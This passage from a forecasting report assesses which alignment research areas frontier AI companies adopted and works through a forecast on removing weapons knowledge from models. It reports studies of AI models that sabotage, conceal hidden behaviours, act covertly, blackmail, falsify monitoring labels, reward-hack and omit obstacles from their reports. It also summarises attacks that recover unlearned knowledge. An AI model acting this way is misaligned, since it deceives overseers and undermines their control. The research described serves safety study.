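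How Anthropic used these models matters more than the number of posts. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a new model can't tell whether the model is safe or the audit is weak. With a model organism, researchers know what is wrong, so they can measure how often an audit finds it. *AuditBench* (2026) describes 56 models built with hidden behaviours for this purpose. The models also had to conceal these behaviours, so one set of instructions told a language model to rewrite any revealing answer and to prefer an off-topic reply to one that hinted at the behaviour.

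Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releases. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic openly and included two harmless models. A person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The test was small, since someone who knew there were three saboteurs and guessed at random would have picked them correctly one time in ten. The test also does not show that the audit would catch a saboteur that tried to hide.

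Anthropic also used this kind of auditing agent on a model it released. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found behaviours described in the Claude 4 system card. For example, when Claude Opus 4 talked to a copy of itself for long enough, it very often began to express spiritual bliss. Anthropic had tested whether its agents could uncover hidden goals, which connects model organisms, though only indirectly, to the second level of adoption, use in testing.

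The forecast failed more clearly for OpenAI, because the study's qualification covered only Anthropic. Outside researchers had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) then studied the effect at OpenAI by deliberately making additional misaligned models.

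Researchers had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Copies trained on good advice did not become misaligned. A reasoning model also became misaligned when they used reinforcement learning to reward it for wrong answers.

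To find the cause, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions to compare GPT-4o's internal signals before and after the training. They narrowed the directions to 1,000 whose activity had risen, then to the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. One of the ten corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the altered copies. In one experiment, training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely.

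This work could help OpenAI's business, since a company that sells coding agents has a reason to find misbehavior in its models before its customers do. The toxic-persona signal sometimes revealed a problem before ordinary tests did, so a developer could use it as an early warning during training. When the team rewarded a model for reward hacking on real coding tasks, the model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious.

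DeepMind is harder to score. Two of its interpretability researchers, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, co-wrote the 2025 paper *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, but its first author worked elsewhere. Under the 2024 study's rule, the paper would count only if DeepMind's website linked to it. The prediction of little change was wrong for Anthropic and OpenAI and is undecided for DeepMind.

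More research on model organisms does not make the results reliable. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that interpretability results from these models depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them. Narrow training can also leave traces in a model's internal signals that reveal what it was trained to do. An auditor who succeeds by reading those traces might fail on a model that became deceptive during ordinary training. The paper proposes checking that a model organism's internal signals and written reasoning look natural before drawing conclusions from it.

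### Honesty

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more research on honesty because customers need answers they can trust. This argument is weaker for some kinds of honesty. Customers want a model to get facts right and admit when it doesn't know, but they may also like one that flatters them. Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

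The data from Strauss and colleagues fit this distinction. Universities in their sample published about 2.3 papers on generative AI for every company paper. The ratio was only 1.2 (28 papers to 24) for work on hallucinations, factual mistakes and coding errors, so companies were unusually interested in accuracy. The ratio was 2.7 (16 to 6) for work on flattery, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking.

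A 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explains one cause of the accuracy problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses can only gain, so training to do well on these tests teaches it to guess. The researchers proposed telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting points for mistakes:

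penalty for a wrong answer = *t* / (1 − *t*)

With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), so it should say that it doesn't know. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.6 points on average. This change rewards honesty on the benchmark, but the developers who write the benchmarks have to adopt it.

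In April 2025, public complaints that GPT-4o had become excessively agreeable led OpenAI to withdraw an update within days of releasing it. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Later that year, DeepMind researchers published a way to train a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt hints at what the user wants to hear.

Anthropic has gone further in studying whether models report truthfully on themselves. At least six of its 60 blog entries study whether a model accurately describes its abilities, its reasoning or what it learned in training. In one, researchers found that reasoning models do not always reveal the reasoning behind their answers. In another, they tested lie detectors and ways of eliciting honesty on a collection of deliberately dishonest models. The study expected honesty research to grow and work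 on such models to stagnate, but here the honesty research relied on them.

The amount of growth depends on which papers count as honesty research. Delaney and colleagues counted three across all three companies, but Anthropic's blog alone lists four from the same period that could qualify, including the 2023 paper on flattery and one on whether models know what they know. They may have placed some of these in other categories, since each paper could have only one. The forecast of growth still looks right, because all three companies published on honesty and OpenAI now tests for it before release. In one such test, OpenAI found that its newer models omit more obstacles from their reports, so more research on honesty does not guarantee more honest models.

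### Power-seeking, unlearning and control

The study forecast that if companies' models became capable enough to show power-seeking, the companies would have more reason to research it and the work would become easier, and both happened.

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found covert actions in simulated tasks by OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and by models from Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. OpenAI then trained its models against this behaviour, which made it much rarer but did not eliminate it.

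Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models in 2025. Anthropic wrote in its account of the exercise that its alignment team was increasingly focused on testing how models behave in simulated high-stakes situations. By July 2026, its staff had published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels for AI monitoring or coached whistleblowers.

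DeepMind's product documentation, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), reports tests of whether the model could understand its own situation and pursue a hidden goal without arousing suspicion, for example while handling customer-support tickets. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all 50 attempts on eight of the eleven tests of situational awareness, and had low success rates on three of the five stealth tests. Google concluded that the model had not reached the company's danger threshold. All three companies have therefore used power-seeking research in testing, although Google's tests measure whether a model could deceive its overseers, not whether it would.

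Work on unlearning and related ways to remove dangerous knowledge also grew, at least at Anthropic. The companies have moved towards control too. The study's forecast included this possibility if outsiders showed that control was promising.

### Multi-agent safety and safety by design

Multi-agent safety is the hardest category to score. Delaney and colleagues expected it to become more relevant as companies built agents, but thought unclear responsibility would hold it back. If a trading agent from one company and a pricing agent from another cause a crash together, neither developer is clearly responsible. The companies might also have to cooperate on research, which could raise antitrust concerns.

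This argument is weaker when one company runs all the agents. Developers now sell and use teams of agents built on a single model, and they are clearly responsible for what those teams do. In April 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that such teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. That is one entry in 60, so the category stayed small, and the forecast was right to predict little change in the number of papers. But the Hugging Face attack gives developers a strong reason to expand this work, so the forecast may look worse by 2028.

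The prediction for safety by design was right. This category includes AI with mathematical proofs of safety, agent foundations, and systems modelled closely on the human brain. To adopt it, companies would have to replace deep learning, the method behind all their products, with an alternative that nobody has shown to work. Anthropic has not proposed such a replacement in any of the 60 entries on its blog. The field depends mostly on public and philanthropic money. For example, the British government's research agency ARIA had committed £59 million to one programme by 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have supported the area indirectly, as partners in the UK fund that gave LawZero a grant for its alternative design.

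### The four largest categories

The largest categories have lasted, as the study predicted. In February 2025, Anthropic set up a Safeguards Research Team to work on the risks of released models, and later published Petri and Bloom, automated tools for testing how models behave. All three companies still have interpretability teams, though DeepMind's has changed its methods.

The aim of human feedback research has lasted better than its method. None of the 60 summaries on Anthropic's blog mentions human feedback, but several describe ways to train a model when people cannot reliably judge its answers. Much of that work would have counted as enhancing human feedback in the study.

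Delaney and colleagues also expected AI systems to do more of the research themselves. Anthropic's automated researchers, which look for ways to fix alignment failures, are consistent with that forecast. But Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that the team used imperfect tests of misalignment and did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

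### Did the study beat a simpler forecast?

The simplest alternative forecast was that the 2024 shares would persist. This is a fair comparison for the seven small categories, where the study predicted either growth or little change. On the evidence above, five of them grew: honesty, power-seeking, unlearning, control and model organisms. The study got six of the seven right, missing only model organisms, while the persistence forecast got two right.

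However, a category with 0% of papers cannot shrink, so a better simple forecast might be that every small category would grow, which gets five right. The Brier scores assume that "grows somewhat" meant a 70% chance of growth and "little change" a 20% chance. The forecast that everything grows is scored as 70% throughout, and the persistence forecast as 20%. The last two columns show the results if multi-agent safety counts as having grown.

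| Forecast | Right out of 7 | Brier score | Right, if multi-agent grew | Brier score, if multi-agent grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | 6 | 0.15 | 5 | 0.24 |
| Every small category grows | 5 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.15 |
| Shares persist | 2 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.55 |

The study clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. Its lead over the better simple rule, the persistence forecast, depends on how one judges a single category with one or two papers. If honesty and unlearning had not really grown, the two would tie at four each. The incentives analysis was most informative about safety by design, which it correctly predicted would stay small.

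### Which incentive misled the authors

The forecast's errors came mainly from its assumption about regulation. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to avoid research that makes new rules more likely, but some people at Anthropic wanted officials to see the evidence. In 2025, Anthropic staff put models in a fictional company and gave them the opportunity to blackmail an employee. The test used ordinary models rather than model organisms, but it could alarm people just as much. A member of the alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

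A reader of the study had already questioned this assumption in the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post. If researchers tried to build deceptive models and found it difficult, the result would suggest that alignment is easier than people feared and weaken the case for regulation. A company's incentive therefore depends on what it expects to find as well as whether it wants to be regulated.

The study did not anticipate that company policy would also create demand for model organisms. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the chance that Anthropic's released models would act against people's interests and contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. A company that has to defend such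 a judgement needs audits it can trust, and model organisms help to test those audits.

The study misjudged usefulness in a different way, because it mainly considered whether research would improve products. Model organisms are useful to the staff who decide whether a product is safe to release. They are also fairly cheap, since researchers can make one by giving an existing model some extra training. Model organisms would have looked more attractive if the study had treated cost as a separate incentive.

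Reputation affected OpenAI differently because outsiders were the first to find emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Once the flaw was public, OpenAI had less to lose by studying it and something to gain by showing that it could explain and fix it. Delaney and colleagues might have predicted Anthropic's work correctly with a separate forecast for each company. OpenAI's work would have been harder to predict, because it depended on someone else finding the problem.

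## Making a forecast: a worked example

A forecaster can turn the four signals into a probability in six steps:

1. Word the question so that two people who read the same documents would agree on the answer.
2. Choose a base rate from similar past cases.
3. Adjust it for the four signals and for anything the developers have disclosed about the method.
4. Estimate how likely adoption would be without outside support.
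5. Write down a probability and a date for reviewing it.
6. Score the forecast after the deadline.

The example is whether a frontier developer will remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, from a model it releases. Researchers quickly improved methods for removing such knowledge in 2025 and 2026, and Fabien Roger of Anthropic made a forecast about them in his exchange with Rohin Shah.

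### How to remove knowledge from a model

A language model learns facts during pretraining. Developers then train it to refuse dangerous questions and often screen its answers with classifiers, but the facts stay in the model. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing and run it without the classifiers. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, says in the think tank's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that removing the safeguards from open-weight models was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

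Data filtering keeps the facts out from the start. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier at Anthropic to score each training document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold and trained new models on the rest. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so:

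share of above-chance score removed = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. Among the classifiers, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the team's test documents, but a two-step filter that included it slightly raised the WMDP score.

Filtering takes little compute. The pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents, and a small classifier checks only those. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the compute used to train the model.

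Unlearning starts from a finished model and changes its parameters. Ordinary training makes the next word of a text more likely, and a simple form of unlearning does the reverse for the dangerous text while it protects everything else:

training goal = minimise [ loss on text to keep − *k* × loss on text to forget ]

Here *k* sets how hard the method pushes the model to forget. But the model may stop showing the knowledge without losing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that changed a model's internal signals but not its parameters. The attack brought accuracy on WMDP's biology questions back to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data can restore the knowledge, according to work cited in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026).

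Open Philanthropy therefore set a strict test for robust unlearning in its 2025 call. Attackers get the model's parameters and some of the removed facts, and try to recover the rest. Suppose a model has unlearned 100 facts, and the attackers retrain it on 60 of them. If it can then answer questions about the other 40, those answers must still have been in the model, because the retraining cannot have taught them. Open Philanthropy wrote that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information.

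Gradient routing is a training method that controls where a model stores knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a version called GRAM, which the company developed with AE Studio. GRAM adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text, for example, changes only the virology group. The developer can later delete that group, or leave it in place for a trusted laboratory. With four such groups, one training run produces 2⁴, or 16, versions of the model.

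GRAM matched data filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A related method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also handled mislabelled documents well, which matters because when a filter misses a document, the whole network trains on it. But that method uses more computing than filtering.

### How long does the removal last?

The strongest results come from experiments on learning speed. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This slowed the largest models' learning of the removed subject by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute, and the slowdown grew with model size.

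Other experiments had results more favorable to attackers. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The filtered models became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but fine-tuning on the removed virus families restored their performance. Even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost only about $80 in computing.

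*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with unlearning steps throughout pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the missing knowledge as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the protein models, the attack would cost about $1,600 instead of $80, which would not stop a determined group. The comparison is loose because the models differ. Besides computing, the attacker also needs the right data, which the attacker isn't given in Open Philanthropy's test.

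### What developers had done by late 2026

OpenAI has already used data filtering on two open-weight models that it released. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered out "certain harmful data" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) says that OpenAI reused the filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. This puts filtering at the third level of adoption, and perhaps the fourth. But an outside reviewer who compared the larger model's biology results with those of OpenAI's earlier models could not tell whether the filtering had made any difference.

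Other documents use similar words for different practices. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering" to reduce harmful outputs, including sexual content, hate speech and personal data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses "safety pretraining data filtering" for removing personal data and sexual material. OpenAI's public summary of GPT-6 Astra's training content, which the EU's AI Act requires, lists "safety filtering" without specifying what was filtered out. A forecaster who searched only for such phrases would count all of these as removal of dangerous knowledge.

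Anthropic has explained why it prefers its classifiers over filtering training data. In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on its safeguards against misuse, wrote that filtering only the most specific information about weapons had little effect on what its models could do. He thought broader filtering might work, but would probably remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He also expected models to find missing facts with their research tools.

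A *Deep Ignorance* researcher replied that the account left important questions open. He asked whether Anthropic had tried replacing the removed documents with ordinary biology text, which had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge in his team's work. He also suggested giving most customers a filtered model and giving registered scientists a second model trained on the removed material as well. GRAM could produce both models in one training run, but it has not been applied to any production model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be".

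*Artificial intelligence* (The Irish Times, September 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were guarding against biological misuse by blocking queries, vetting users who want advanced capabilities and monitoring accounts. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) found that OpenAI's latest flagship remained highly capable on biology tests when the safeguards were off. The safeguards therefore restrict access to biology knowledge that the model still has.

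### Roger's forecast

In early 2025, Roger thought robust unlearning and gradient routing were so far from a solution that developers would not do anything good enough by default. But if researchers clearly succeeded, he expected developers to adopt the result because it would be more robust than refusal training and monitoring, and plausibly cheaper.

The first prediction has held up so far. The second is untested because no method has yet met Roger's condition at frontier scale. Wei's account gives a reason to doubt it, though. Roger compared the burden of removal with that of refusals and monitoring. If removal also takes away useful scientific knowledge, developers may prefer the older safeguards even after the method works. GRAM partly addresses this objection, since trusted scientists could keep access to the knowledge, but it does not stop a model from looking up what it lacks.

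### Wording the question

A natural wording would be: "Will a frontier developer use unlearning or data filtering to remove dangerous knowledge from a released model by the end of 2028?" A generous reader could already answer yes because of gpt-oss. A more useful question asks for removal that works:

Will at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind report, in a system card or technical report published by 31 December 2028, that it used data filtering, unlearning or gradient routing to remove knowledge of biological or chemical weapons from a released model, with both of these results?

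- The removal cut the model's above-chance score on a test of dangerous knowledge by at least half, compared with a similar model that kept the knowledge.
- Attackers who had the model's parameters and some of the removed facts recovered less than half of the lost score on the other facts.

Chen and colleagues' filter would not meet the first condition, because it removed only a third of the above-chance score. Open-weight and closed models both count. The question resolves "no" if no developer publishes the tests, even if one uses a method that would pass them.

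### A base rate from city governments

The earlier table of twelve methods is one source for a base rate. Six of them reached a released model, but the table favours methods that people remember. If it left out one failed method for every method it included, the share would be 6 out of 24, or 25%.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) offers a better sample, although from a different field. It follows 73 randomised trials of nudges that the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office helped 30 American cities run between 2015 and 2019. A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter about an unpaid fine. The researchers had the records of every trial, including the failures, and from March 2021 they asked each city department whether it had used a tested nudge since the trial.

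The cities had adopted the nudge in 20 cases, or 27%. Adoption depended little on the strength of the evidence. It was 25% when the measured effect was negative and 30% when it was positive and statistically significant. The best predictor was whether the trial had changed a message the city already sent. Cities kept 14 of 21 nudges in existing messages (67%) and 6 of 52 in new ones (12%). Academics and nudge specialists had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55.

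DellaVigna and colleagues explain this mainly by organisational inertia. A department that already sends a letter has staff and a routine for it, so it only has to change the wording. With a new letter, someone has to set up the routine again. City employees said that support from decision-makers would help them adopt nudges more than extra evidence would.

Several of these findings probably apply to AI companies. Tested methods often go unused even when they are cheap and effective, and methods that change an existing step are more likely to be adopted. Developers already clean their training data, so they could add a filter for dangerous documents to that step. GRAM changes the network's design, which is like setting up a new letter.

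The cities had agreed to the trials and helped design them, whereas a developer may know a university's method only from a paper, so 27% looks too high for outside research. Competition could also lower the rate, because developers can lose customers to each other and cities don't face that risk when they reword a fine. One reason to expect a higher rate is that frontier developers employ people whose job is to prevent misuse, while a city may have nobody responsible for a particular letter.

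### The calculation in odds

Odds make it easier to combine several pieces of evidence. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so 25% is 1 to 3. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how often the evidence appears among adopted methods divided by how often it appears among the rest.

The nudge study gives a measured example. Fourteen of the 20 adopted nudges were in existing messages, compared with seven of the 53 that cities dropped:

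likelihood ratio = (14/20) / (7/53) = 5.3

Before anyone knows the type of message, the odds of adoption are 20 to 53, or 0.38. Multiplying by 5.3 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%, which is the rate DellaVigna and colleagues observed.

Nobody has comparable counts for alignment methods, so the ratios below are judgements. The forecast starts at 25%, close to the figures in both the corrected table and the nudge study.

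| Evidence | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product reliability | 0.7 | Customers don't notice missing weapons knowledge, but scientists may notice gaps in biology |
| Cost | 0.8 | Filtering needs little computing, but strong filtering may remove useful science |
| Legal demand | 1.3 | The EU code lists data filtering as an example and does not require it |
| Recruiting value | 1.0 | No clear effect |
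| Existing routine | 1.5 | Developers already clean their data, though the other methods add new steps |
| Developers' statements | 0.5 | Anthropic prefers classifiers and has not used GRAM in production |
| Strict wording | 0.5 | A developer must run two demanding tests and publish the results |

odds = 1/3 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 1.3 × 1.0 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.091

probability = 0.091 / 1.091 = 8%

The first five ratios nearly cancel out and would leave the forecast at about 27%. The last two lower it to 8%, so developers' disclosures and the question's requirements matter more here than the four signals. The ratio for an existing routine is 1.5, much smaller than the 5.3 from the cities, because only one of the three methods fits the routine and the setting is very different.

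### How far the answer moves

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Low value | Forecast | High value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 3% | 50% | 21% |
| Product reliability | 0.5 | 6% | 1.0 | 12% |
| Cost | 0.5 | 5% | 1.5 | 15% |
| Legal demand | 1.0 | 7% | 2.0 | 12% |
| Existing routine | 1.0 | 6% | 3.0 | 15% |
| Developers' statements | 0.3 | 5% | 0.8 | 13% |
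| Strict wording | 0.3 | 5% | 0.8 | 13% |

No single change brings the forecast above 21%. The base rate has the largest effect, so a forecaster should spend more time on it than on fine distinctions between the signals. Setting every input to its low value gives a forecast below 1%, and setting every input to its high value gives 85%. Someone who is slightly optimistic on every row can therefore reach a very different answer, even though each judgement looks reasonable.

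Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Two of them overlap, because the loss of useful science is one of the main reasons Anthropic gave for preferring classifiers. Removing the ratio for that loss, to avoid counting it twice, raises the forecast from 8% to 10%.

### Checking for adoption by default

Roger's reasoning gives a second way to reach the number. Suppose there is a 25% chance that researchers produce a convincing, robust method by early 2028. If they do, the chance that a developer uses it and publishes both tests by the end of that year might be 40%. If they don't, it might be 2%. Then:

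*p*₁ = 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 11.5%

Someone who put more trust in Roger's second prediction could use 80% instead of 40%, which gives 21.5%.

The same calculation can be used to estimate what outside funding might add. If the chance of a convincing method without the funding is 15%, *p*₀ is 7.7%, and the funding raises the chance of adoption by 3.8 percentage points. For the weaker filtering that OpenAI already uses, the gain is close to zero. The estimate for robust methods is uncertain partly because Anthropic helped to develop GRAM and may continue the research without a grant.

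The two routes give 8–10% and 11.5%. A forecast of 10% is a reasonable compromise.

### The review date

Without a review date, a forecaster can easily miss evidence that should change the answer. A sensible date here is 30 June 2027, or earlier if one of the three companies releases a new open-weight model. Such a release matters because filtering protects these models in a way that classifiers cannot, and because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

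The forecaster should also decide in advance how much particular events would change the forecast. If Anthropic announced that it had used GRAM on a released Claude model, a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the odds from 0.11 to 0.44 and the forecast from 10% to 31%. If OpenAI released another open-weight model with the same light filtering as before, a ratio of 0.7 would lower the forecast from 10% to 7%.

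The forecast should fall as time passes if no developer qualifies. If the 10% is spread evenly over 2027 and 2028 and no developer has qualified by the end of 2027, the remaining chance is 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.01 for this forecast if the question resolves "no" and 0.81 if it resolves "yes". A forecaster who stayed at the base rate of 25% would score 0.06 or 0.56. If the true chance is 10%, the average scores are:

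forecast of 10%: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.090

forecast of 25%: 0.9 × 0.0625 + 0.1 × 0.5625 = 0.113

The honest forecast scores better on average, but the outcome of a single question is weak evidence of skill, so a fairer test uses several. Suppose a forecaster gives 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80% to five methods, and developers adopt the last three. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.15. Someone who gave 25% to all five would have a worse score of 0.36, so the adjustments helped in this invented case. Most of the forecaster's error comes from the 30% forecast, which is the first one to re-examine.

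### How forecasts go wrong

Bad scores are more useful when the forecaster can tell what caused them. Five mistakes leave different traces:

- Counting papers as use: forecasts of publication turn out well, while forecasts about released models are too high. Gradient routing would catch out a forecaster who made this mistake, since it had several promising papers by late 2026 but Anthropic had not put GRAM into production.
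- Uptake of a weakened version: the method's name appears in a model card, but the tests show little change. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss may be an example. The conditions in the question above are there to catch this.
- Later abandonment: a method appears in one system card and is missing from the next, or the developer describes a replacement. The forecaster should check at least two successive models and ask the company before treating silence as proof.
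- One company taken for all: the errors for one developer point in the opposite direction from the errors for the others. Wei's argument about useful science applies to closed models with classifiers, so it is a poor guide to a company that plans to release open weights.
- A shock that moves every incentive at once: forecasts for several methods miss in the same direction within a few months, as forecasts made before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 could have done for monitoring and containment.

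A developer can meet the first three conditions without disclosing it. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies could filter their data this way, "and who knows if they do it". A forecaster whose "no" depends on missing documents should record that, and correct the score if a later disclosure shows the developer had met the conditions in time.

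A forecaster can allow for a shock by treating it as a separate case. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, told The Irish Times that he expected a moment of alarm about AI and biology like the one that Anthropic's Mythos model had caused for hacking. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a serious biological incident involving AI before the deadline, that the chance of qualifying removal would then be 25%, and that it is otherwise 8%:

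0.15 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.08 = 10.6%

The shock adds less than three percentage points because developers can tighten a classifier or restrict access within days, whereas filtering requires them to train a new model. If the incident came late in 2028, a filtered model might not be ready before the deadline. When a shock makes several forecasts wrong at once, the forecaster should treat them as roughly one mistake, since they share a cause.
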